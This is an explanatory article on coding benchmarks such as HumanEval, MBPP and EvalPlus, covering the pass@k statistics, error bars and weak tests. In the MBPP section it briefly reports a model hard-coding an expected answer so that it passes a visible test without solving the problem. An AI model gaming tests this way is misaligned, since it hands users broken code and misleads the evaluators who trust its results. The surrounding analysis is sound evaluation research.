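# Limits of function-level unit-test benchmarks: HumanEval, pass@k and MultiPL-E

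## How a function-level coding benchmark works

A function-level benchmark measures how well a language model writes code. The model is given a set of small programming problems and has to write a single self-contained function for each one. A function is a named piece of code that takes some input and returns a result. Software then runs the function on a few inputs and compares each result with the expected output specified in the benchmark. Each comparison is a unit test. The score is roughly the share of problems for which the model's function passes every test.

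The best-known benchmark of this type is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. OpenAI published it in 2021 alongside Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub, and it has remained in use years after that model was retired. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker et al., 2025), a review of 273 benchmarks, reports 82,000 downloads of HumanEval from one site in July 2025. Google researchers released a similar set, Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), within weeks of HumanEval. Other groups have since added tests to both sets and translated them into other programming languages.

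### From comparing text to running code

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code as they graded machine translation, by comparing it with a reference solution supplied with the benchmark. The usual measure was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words two texts share. BLEU is a tolerable proxy for the quality of a translated sentence, but it suits programs badly because the same program can be written in so many ways. Renaming the variables lowers the overlap with the reference without changing the program's behaviour. A wrong digit in a condition can break the program but hardly changes the overlap.

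In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether BLEU scores track correctness. They sampled many answers from the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, computed each answer's BLEU score against the reference solution, and separated the answers that passed the unit tests from those that failed. Within a problem, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The result is hard to dispute because a program that fails a test behaves differently from the reference on at least one input. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced MBPP, also found that BLEU tracked correctness poorly and gave renamed identifiers as one reason.

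So Chen and colleagues scored functional correctness instead, by running the code and checking whether it passed tests. Researchers had already used this approach for turning pseudocode into code and for translating between programming languages. Chen and colleagues thought the most convincing argument for it was that programmers judge one another's work this way. Many teams accept new code only once it passes its tests, and a few write the tests before the code. A failed test proves a program wrong, but passing a handful of tests doesn't prove that it works on untried inputs. How much that matters depends on the quality of the tests.

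### One problem from prompt to verdict

Every HumanEval problem has a signature (the line that gives the function's name and inputs), a docstring (the plain-language description inside a Python function, used here as the task statement), a reference solution and unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The OpenAI dataset card lists five fields per problem: an identifier, the prompt, the reference solution, the tests, and the name of the function the tests should call. The model receives only the prompt, which is the signature plus the docstring. The tests are "hidden" in that the prompt omits them, but anyone can download them.

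One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print in full is to write a function called `solution` that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. In one of the docstring's three examples, the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12, which is 5 plus 7, so positions must be counted from zero, as in Python. Counting from one would select 8 and 1, and because 8 is even, the answer would be 1.

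Put together for a test run, and with the docstring and tests much shortened, the problem looks like this:

```python
def solution(lst):                        # prompt
    """Add up the odd numbers that stand
    in even positions of the list."""
    return sum(lst[i] for i in range(len(lst))    # completion
               if i % 2 == 0 and lst[i] % 2 == 1)

def check(candidate):                     # hidden tests
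    assert candidate([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12

check(solution)                           # starts the tests
```

The two lines after the docstring are the completion, the part the model wrote. They add up the odd numbers at even positions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same problem, called samples, can differ. A single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.17 chance of passing this problem's tests. The chance was 0.9 on a problem that only requires adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005 on one that requires undoing a simple text cipher.

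Small models could still fail the same problem five years later. *DiffGate* (2026), a paper on training small models with help from a larger one, compares two training methods on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, using a version of HumanEval with extra tests. All 16 samples from the model trained by one method passed. All 16 from the other failed, and the answer printed in the paper shows why. It tests for `i % 2 == 1` instead of `i % 2 == 0`, which amounts to numbering the positions from one. *DiffGate* chose the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does illustrate the trouble with BLEU, because the right and wrong answers are nearly the same text.

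A model's output has to be cut off at the end of the function before it can be tested. Codex was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and such models do not reliably stop there themselves. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages, gives an example in which a model called InCoder received only the first line of a function named `mean`. It wrote that function, then went on to write functions for the variance, the standard deviation and several others. Stop sequences prevent this by ending the sampling as soon as certain strings appear. Chen and colleagues used five: a new line that begins with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. These work because Python indents the body of a function, so a `def` at the left margin starts another function, while a helper function nested inside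 the first is indented and does not end the sampling.

Prompts have changed because newer models follow instructions. EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, puts a request above the signature and docstring, asking the model to implement the function and return only the code. Not all models comply. *DiffGate* describes answers that continued past the function into test code the model had written. Because the benchmark runs the whole answer, an error in the extra code can make a correct function fail.

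The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs the code in isolation and records the outcome. Isolation matters because nobody has read the code before it runs. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's answers inside gVisor, a container system that puts an emulated layer between a program and the host machine, and added firewall rules against unwanted network connections. OpenAI's public harness, *human eval*, comes with the line that executes the code disabled, so that users have to find the safety warning before enabling it. An adaptation by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many public models and datasets, takes the usual precautions of giving each program its own process, a temporary folder and a time limit, and disabling functions that delete files or kill other processes. According to a comment in the code, these precautions do not amount to a security sandbox.

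The harness runs the assembled program and records "passed" if it reaches the last line, "failed" if it raises an error, and "timed out" if it takes too long. A Python `assert` raises an error when its condition is false, so the first failed test ends the run and the harness doesn't count how many tests passed.

This makes the scoring strict. Another problem asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive number in a list, with `None`, Python's empty value, in place of either one that does not exist. Cassano and colleagues reproduce a Codex answer that is correct for lists containing both kinds of number. When a list has no negatives, the code tries to take the maximum of `None` and crashes. The answer passes one of the three tests they show but scores zero. APPS, a slightly earlier benchmark of competition problems, had also reported the percentage of tests passed, mainly because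 so few programs passed them all. Chen and colleagues chose not to use that measure, even when they ran Codex on APPS.

The hidden tests can add fairly little to the prompt. *HumanEval on Latest GPT Models* (2024) prints the tests for a problem about the even digits between two numbers. Four of them compare an output with an expected list, and another is the line `assert True`, which cannot fail. The four comparisons are still enough to catch a natural misreading. The sample answer printed beside them collects even numbers rather than even digits, so for the range from 2 to 10 it includes 10 in its list and fails the first test.

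For a full evaluation, the harness repeats this routine many times. The example run in OpenAI's instructions tests 200 samples for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 programs, in about 16 minutes. The harness then uses the passes and failures to compute pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests, averaged over the problems.

### Why OpenAI wrote its own problems

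Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which could already contain solutions to exercises collected from the web. They point out that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that had supplied part of APPS. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may simply reproduce an answer instead of solving the problem.

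OpenAI's engineers and researchers therefore wrote all 164 problems by hand. This ruled out copying by script, but the paper states that it does not guarantee the problems are new. One of them is to decide whether a number is prime, a beginner exercise that has long been posted on GitHub. Publishing HumanEval on GitHub also made it likely that later training data would contain the problems, according to the OpenAI dataset card.

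### The first scores

With one sample per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, or about 47 of its 164 problems. GPT-3, the general-purpose model from which Codex descended, solved none. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and some GitHub code in its training data, solved 11.4%. Chen and colleagues compared the problems' difficulty to that of simple job-interview questions, and they expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to do better than Codex.

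HumanEval's early scores were close to ideal for a new benchmark because they ranked the models clearly and left plenty of room for improvement. Within the Codex family, scores rose steadily with model size, from 2% at 12 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion. Koohestani and colleagues report that recent models score close to 100%, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the leading models.

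### MBPP and its visible tests

MBPP has 974 problems, about six times as many as HumanEval. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* describes them as solvable by entry-level programmers. Crowd workers wrote the problems and were free to consult the web, which protects less against contamination than OpenAI's method. The Google team checked and cleaned up 426 of the problems by hand and released those as a separate subset.

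The larger difference is in the prompt. An MBPP problem has a one-sentence description and three assertions. In the original design, the prompt includes all three assertions, and the same three are used to check the model's answer. They are included because the prompt has no function signature, so without them a model could only guess the function's name and inputs. For example, one problem is to find the smallest missing element in a sorted array. Its assertions call a function named `smallest_missing` with a list and two further numbers that are not in the description.

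Because MBPP prompts include the test assertions, a model can write code that fits only those tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* describes a problem about Woodall numbers (numbers of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1) in which the model hard-coded the expected answer, which passes the test without computing anything. When Cassano and colleagues prepared MBPP for translation, they removed the assertions from the prompt, kept them as hidden tests, and added a signature to each problem to specify the function's name. Their version is therefore harder than the original, although scores on both are reported as MBPP scores.

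## Pass@k: the formula, its assumptions and its margin of error

For each problem, the harness counts the samples it tested (n) and those that passed every test (c). The pass@k formula uses these counts to calculate the problem's contribution to the score.

### Counting the groups that fail

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples for each problem and record whether any passed. This estimate is right on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the score can vary considerably between runs. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 samples per problem and used the same 200 to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

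Their formula rests on a counting argument. Suppose a model writes 10 samples, 3 pass, and the aim is to estimate pass@5. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 samples. A group of 5 contains no correct answer only if all its members come from the 7 failures, and there are C(7, 5) = 21 such groups. So 21 in 252 groups fail, or 0.083, and the other 0.917 contain at least one correct answer. In general, the estimate for one problem is:

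1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples failed, no group can consist entirely of failures and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated experiments would approach the true value. To see why, let p be the true chance that one sample passes. Any k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all possible groups of k in which every sample failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ, even though the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over every possible value of c.

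Computing the formula directly is awkward because C(200, 100) has 59 digits. The HumanEval paper's code cancels the common terms and multiplies the remaining small factors one at a time. In the example, the factors are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, whose product is again 0.083.

### Why the obvious shortcut scores too low

A simpler method estimates p as c/n and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. With 3 passes in 10 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 instead of 0.917.

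The shortcut is equivalent to drawing k samples from the n with replacement, so the same failed answer can come up more than once. Unlike a fresh attempt, a repeated failure has no chance of passing, so the shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. For example, suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of passing, and pass@2, whose true value is 0.75, is estimated from two samples. The samples contain zero, one or two passes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, averaging 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, averaging 0.75.

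The shortcut's bias shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that uses it will tend to report a higher score for the same model if it draws more samples. Chen and colleagues found that the bias did not fully disappear even when n was more than five times k.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, especially when n is close to k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, calculates the worst-case noise and recommends setting n to two to four times k. The 200 samples that Chen and colleagues drew for pass@100 are at the bottom of that range. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance for a single problem. They also point out that when no sample passes, the estimate and the standard error computed from the data are both 0 for every k, although the true chance of passing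 may be above zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each sample would fail all 200 about 13% of the time.

### Samples are attempts, not tests

The derivation assumes n independent attempts at the same problem. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against using the number of unit tests as n and the number of passed tests as c. In their example, one program passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Each passes 40% of its tests and so fails under HumanEval's rule. With k = 5, however, the formula gives 0.976 for the first program and 1.000 for the second, so the program with the shorter test suite gets a perfect score.

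One mistake in calculating pass@k is to treat the tests of one program as if they were separate programs. If the program is wrong, passing some of its tests is no evidence that another attempt would be right. On synthetic data for three simulated agents, Jiang and colleagues found that this error raised pass@5 from 0.00–0.12 to 0.96–0.98. They write that current benchmarks make this mistake, but their demonstration uses an implementation in their own framework, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

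### Two models with the same pass@1

At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the average chance of passing. Very different models can share that average. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), a different paper with the same main title, compares two imaginary models. One always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5.

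With ten attempts, the all-or-nothing model still solves half the problems, so its pass@10 is 0.5. The coin-flip model fails a problem only if all ten attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so its pass@10 is about 0.999.

If a program can check answers automatically, the coin-flip model is far more useful than the all-or-nothing model, because ten attempts almost always include a correct answer. A user who gets a single unchecked answer does equally well on average with either model, but may be able to learn which kinds of problem to avoid giving the all-or-nothing model.

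### Who picks the correct answer?

For any k above 1, pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k samples is correct. Chen and colleagues describe this as scoring the best sample, picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests. A programmer using an autocomplete tool usually has no such oracle and wants to see one suggestion.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured how much the hidden tests help in choosing among samples. It used Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on about 50,000 problems built from correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem when the hidden tests were used to pick among them. When the sample with the highest mean log-probability (the average log of the probability the model gave each token) was picked instead, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain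 from 100 samples therefore depended on having the tests.

Ranking samples by the sum of their log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly worse than picking one at random. A sum penalises longer answers because every extra token lowers it. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code, and picked the sample from which that model was most likely to reproduce the original docstring. This beat random choice but not ranking by mean log-probability.

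When a task comes with public examples, they can take the oracle's place. In APPS, a set of competition problems, each task statement includes three examples of inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from Codex for each problem and kept only those that passed the three examples. On the introductory problems, a single answer drawn from the remaining samples was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered answer and 20.2% for unfiltered pass@100. A high pass@k can therefore be useful where tests already exist, as they often do in software projects, but it doesn't help find the right answer without them.

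### Why the best temperature rises with k

Temperature controls how much sampling departs from the model's most likely answer. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. They attribute this to the greater variety of answers at higher temperatures, since pass@k gives full credit if even one of the k answers is correct.

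Suppose, for example, that at a low temperature a model has a 0.9 chance of solving one problem on each attempt and no chance of solving another. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 0.45 and its pass@100 is 0.5. Now suppose that a higher temperature lowers the first chance to 0.6 and raises the second to 0.03. Pass@1 falls to 0.315. But 100 attempts are virtually certain to solve the first problem and have a 0.95 chance of solving the second, so pass@100 rises to 0.98.

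A fair comparison at several values of k therefore requires tuning the temperature separately for each, as Chen and colleagues did. For GPT-Neo, an open model trained partly on code, they reported the best result from three temperatures. Picking the best of several noisy scores on the same 164 problems tends to inflate a model's score slightly, so it helps to know how many settings the evaluators tried.

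Temperature also complicates the comparison between Codex-S's one-sample score and its score with ranking. Chen and colleagues say they used temperature 0 for its pass@1, which was 37.7%, but one of their captions lists 0.8 for all the samples. Elsewhere they report a single-sample score of 32.2% at 0.8. If the 37.7% came from temperature 0, ranking by mean log-probability added about 12 points over a random pick from the same samples, rather than the 7 points between the headline figures.

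### Greedy and sampled pass@1 are different measurements

Evaluators use the name pass@1 for two different quantities. The first is the average chance that a random sample passes. The second, greedy pass@1, is the share of problems that the model passes with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem.

Sampling and greedy decoding can give the same model different scores. On a true-or-false question, a model that gives the right answer in 51% of samples always gives it under greedy decoding, while one that gives it in 49% of samples never does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across such questions, so the sampled score is 67% and the greedy score is 75%. Programs are more complicated because greedy decoding chooses one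 token at a time and may not find the most likely program, but it can still make a problem that the model solves only in some samples pass every time or fail every time.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured the difference on HumanEval by running each model greedily and then 128 times at a temperature of 1. These are four of their seven models, with scores in per cent:

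| Model | Greedy | Mean of 128 sampled runs | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 55.5 | 36.4 | 27.5 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling for all seven models. The gap varied enough between models to change their ranking. Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat Yi-1.5-9B-Chat by 3 points with greedy decoding and lost by almost 5 with sampling. Song and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which is high for code, and did not exclude even the least likely tokens. A lower temperature or a cutoff on unlikely tokens would probably narrow the gap.

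Greedy decoding doesn't always score highest. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) reports that every sampling method it tried could beat greedy decoding on HumanEval with Llama-2-7B. But the greedy score was 2.44%, or 4 problems out of 164, well below what an earlier study had found for the same model. *EVALOOOP* (2025) found almost no difference between greedy decoding and sampling across 13 models on a version of MBPP with extra tests, but it measured how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model could sustain, not pass@1.

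A sampled pass@1 also needs more than one run to be stable, as the last column of the table shows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which studies models that work through tasks in many steps, criticizes many papers for reporting pass@1 from a single run and most for not stating how many runs they used. Two pass@1 scores may not be comparable unless both are reported with the decoding method, the temperature and the number of samples.

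### The error from having only 164 problems

Each HumanEval problem is worth 1/164 of the score, or 0.61 percentage points. A model that scores 95% has failed about eight problems, and it might have failed six or eleven on a slightly different set of the same size.

Miller puts a number on this by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model gives one answer per problem and scores a fraction s on N problems, the standard error is:

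√(s × (1 − s) / N)

For a score of 95% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 164) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 91.7% to 98.3%. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 points. On MBPP's 974 problems, a score of 95% would have a standard error of 0.7 points.

This calculation applies when the score is used to estimate a model's skill on similar problems. It doesn't apply to the narrower question of how many of these 164 problems the model solves, where the only uncertainty comes from random sampling of answers. Greedy decoding removes that uncertainty, apart from small technical variations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this narrower question to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the list. Few people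 care about HumanEval's problems for their own sake, so the broader question is usually the right one.

A weakness of the broader reading is that HumanEval's hand-written problems are not a random sample of any larger set of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu note that random selection is a modelling assumption, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The standard error also leaves out the effects of contamination and of tests that accept wrong code, so it is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty of a single-answer score.

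Drawing more samples per problem reduces the standard error only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3, because repeated attempts at a task give no information about tasks outside the set. The same applies to the 32,800 programs in OpenAI's example run. Miller shows that if the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of the variance comes from random answers and one third from the choice of problems. In that case, unlimited sampling on HumanEval would reduce the standard error from 3.9 points to 2.3.

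Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get the same reduction in variance, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can move the randomness from the answers to the differences between problems. In his true-or-false example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to 0 triples the part of the variance that resampling cannot remove.

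The standard formula becomes unreliable near 100%, where the leading models now score. A model that solves all 164 problems gets a standard error of zero, as if its skill were known exactly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence intervals based on this formula on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 100%. For a perfect score on HumanEval, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%. For 156 correct answers, or 95.1%, it runs from 90.7% to 97.5%.

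### Comparing two models on the same problems

For two models tested on the same problems, a paired comparison works better than two separate error bars. It takes the difference between the models' scores on each problem, then calculates the standard error of the mean difference. A problem that is hard for both models lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference, so pairing helps more when the same problems tend to be hard for both.

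Wang calculated that, for typical pairs of models that score about 50% on HumanEval, the scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level when using separate error bars. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many samples per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing requires the results for each problem, which a leaderboard of total scores doesn't provide.

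For a quick check with one answer per problem, Wang suggests treating the standard error of the paired difference as about equal to that of a single score. At a score of 95%, a lead of less than about 3.3 points could then easily be due to chance.

An exact test gives a similar answer at the top of the scale. Suppose one model solves all 164 problems and another solves 159, so they disagree on five. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same model 6.25% of the time. So even a perfect score is not significantly better than 97% at the 5% level when each model gives one answer per problem. The smallest significant gap below a perfect score is six problems, or 3.7 percentage points.

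### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Pass@k rises with more attempts. For a customer-service agent, a user may care more about whether it works every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of such agents, introduced pass^k for this purpose: the chance that all k attempts succeed. The unbiased estimate uses the same counting argument, but with groups made up entirely of successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

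With 3 passes in 10 samples, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.067. Pass@2 for the same data is 0.533. The shortcut of raising c/n to the power k gives 0.09. This time the bias is upward, because the shortcut can count the same pass more than once.

Reporting pass@1 alongside pass@k for larger values of k can show how training changed a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 simulated business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. They interpret this to mean that the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

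### Cover@tau and the weights inside pass@k

Pass^k and pass@k each summarize a model's results in one number. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@tau, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least tau. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share it solves in at least 80% of attempts on average. Plotting Cover@tau for every tau from 0 to 1 shows how many problems the model can sometimes solve and how many it solves reliably.

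The two imaginary models from earlier now separate clearly:

| Measure | All-or-nothing model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@10 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| pass^10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Cover@0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. For one problem with success chance p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This function starts at 0 when p is 0, and its slope at any point tau is k(1 − tau)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the slope from 0 to p therefore gives back pass@k:

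1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − tau)ᵏ⁻¹ d tau

Extending the integral to 1 changes nothing if values of tau above p count as zero. In other words, the problem contributes the weight k(1 − tau)ᵏ⁻¹ at every tau that it reaches. Averaged over all the problems, the share that reach a given tau is Cover@tau, so:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − tau)ᵏ⁻¹ × Cover@tau d tau

The weights add up to 1, so pass@k is a weighted average. At k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. At k = 10, 89% of the weight falls on values of tau below 0.2, so a high pass@10 mostly reflects how many problems a model solves at least occasionally.

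Their main worry is that a model can raise its pass@k by guessing. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, a model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers. Guessing is a smaller problem for code, since one function has to return the right output for several inputs, but the weighting is the same for any kind of task. Cover@tau also has drawbacks, since it needs enough samples to estimate the success chance on each problem, and a reader has to decide which tau matters.

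### Bayesian estimates

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a range of plausible success chances and narrows it as results come in. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the estimate for a problem with c passes in n samples is (c + 1) / (n + 2). Three passes in 10 give 0.333, and no passes in 10 give 0.083 instead of 0. Averaging over problems gives a score with a credible interval, the range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

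With this starting point, the method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, but it also gives an interval. Hariri and colleagues found that the ranking stabilised after fewer trials than with pass@k. On one mathematics contest it took about 27 trials per problem on average, against about 49. That comparison favours their method, because they took the "correct" order from the average accuracy over 80 trials. Pass@k for k above 1 measures something else and could have a different correct order. Their interval also includes only the uncertainty within each problem, so it applies to the fixed set of problems and not to the wider population that Miller considers.

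In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a related method to estimate from a few attempts how a model would do over many. They fit a smooth distribution to the success chances across all the problems. From 5 trials on each of 3,600 science questions, they estimated measures that depend on 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 points, against 13.7 for the shortcut. On a contest with only 30 problems, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the counting formulas whenever n is at least k, which is easy to arrange for short functions like HumanEval's.

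## Weak tests and wrong reference solutions

A benchmark's tests can give the wrong result for a program in two ways. A false pass is an incorrect program that passes every test, usually because no input triggers the bug. A false failure is a correct program that fails, either because an expected output is wrong or because the tests require behavior the task statement doesn't specify. False passes raise a model's score and false failures lower it. HumanEval's tests and reference solutions have faults that can cause both kinds of error.

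### A wrong answer that passed

Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. EvalPlus (2023), a project that builds stricter tests for existing benchmarks, showed ChatGPT's answer in its conference slides. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a).intersection(set(b)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
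```

The first line of the body collects the shared elements, and the second sorts them. The third turns the list into a set and back, perhaps to remove repeats, although none can be left by then. A Python set keeps no particular order, so this step can undo the sorting. Given the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, the function returns the correct answer, 2, 3, only because the set happens to keep those numbers in order. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. The standard Python interpreter places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 8 comes before 1.

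The answer passed because HumanEval's own tests for problem 58 happen to use numbers that come out in the right order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EvalPlus, reports that the overall pass rate on this problem fell by 28.5% with additional test inputs.

### How EvalPlus makes more tests

Liu and colleagues kept HumanEval's 164 problems and generated new test inputs automatically. The result is called HumanEval+.

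ChatGPT first received a problem's reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to think of difficult or unusual ones. Three such prompts gave about 30 seed inputs per problem. Seeing the code helps the model write inputs with a required structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce.

Asking a large model for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so a simpler program made the rest by type-aware mutation. It picks an input at random from a pool and changes it according to its data type. A whole number goes up or down by one. A list may lose an item, repeat one or gain an altered copy of one, and the same rules apply to lists inside lists. The program also reuses numbers and strings from earlier inputs, so a string of digits, for example, is more likely to stay a string of digits. Every valid new input is added to the pool and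 can be changed again. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 new inputs per problem within an hour.

Some mutated inputs make no sense for the function, such as a negative length. Two correct programs may treat such an input differently, so a test that used it could unfairly fail one of them. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts for 83 of the problems, which are conditions in code that every input must meet. EvalPlus discards inputs that break them.

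The harness then runs the reference solution and the model's answer on the same inputs and compares their outputs, a method called differential testing. This avoids writing thousands of expected outputs by hand, but any mistake in the reference becomes a mistake in the tests, so Liu and colleagues first rewrote and tested all 164 references. The original harness also allowed only three seconds for all of a problem's tests together, but EvalPlus allows each test four times as long as the reference needs, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds.

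ChatGPT therefore chose the inputs but not the expected outputs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models wrote whole test suites for HumanEval+ problems, including the expected outputs, and these suites accepted only 4 to 44% of correct solutions. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution reduced false failures to 5% or less. The remaining suites still rejected 83 to 100% of wrong solutions.

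Finally, Liu and colleagues shrank the collection, because hundreds of tests per problem take a long time to run. They looked for a small subset that ran the same parts of the reference solution as the full set and caught the same planted bugs and the same wrong answers from real models. This reduced the collection to 16.1 tests per problem. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small set, close to its 76.2% on the full one, even though the subset used for each model was chosen without looking at that model's wrong answers.

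They also tried each property separately. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests chosen only to run the same parts of the reference solution, close to its original 88.4%. Programmers often judge a test suite by this property, known as code coverage, but here it accounted for only a fifth of the drop. In problem 58, a single ordinary input runs every line of ChatGPT's answer without exposing the error.

### The scores in 2023

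HumanEval+ has about 764 tests per problem. For the original HumanEval, Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6, while Chen and colleagues reported 7.7. Most of the gap comes from four problems, such as adding two numbers, whose tests compare the answer with the reference on 100 or more random inputs. Liu and colleagues counted each input as a test. Without those inputs, their average is 7.3. The small remaining difference from 7.7 is probably due to another choice about what counts as one test.

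They ran 26 models, all now long superseded. These are greedy pass@1 scores for five of them, in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9 | 12.2 |

GPT-4 went from 145 solved problems to 125, so 20 answers that had counted as correct failed on at least one new input. InCoder lost 6 of its 26, the largest proportional fall under greedy decoding.

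Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, two open models, scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval but higher on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can distort a ranking. The claim is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two problems (1.2 points) and Phind's is six (3.7 points). By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a lead of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance at scores near 65%. The reversal also doesn't appear in the same paper's sampled pass@1 scores, where Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both versions and WizardCoder was behind on both.

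### Errors in the reference solutions

Liu and colleagues compared the outputs of their rewritten reference solutions with those of the originals and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the benchmark. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

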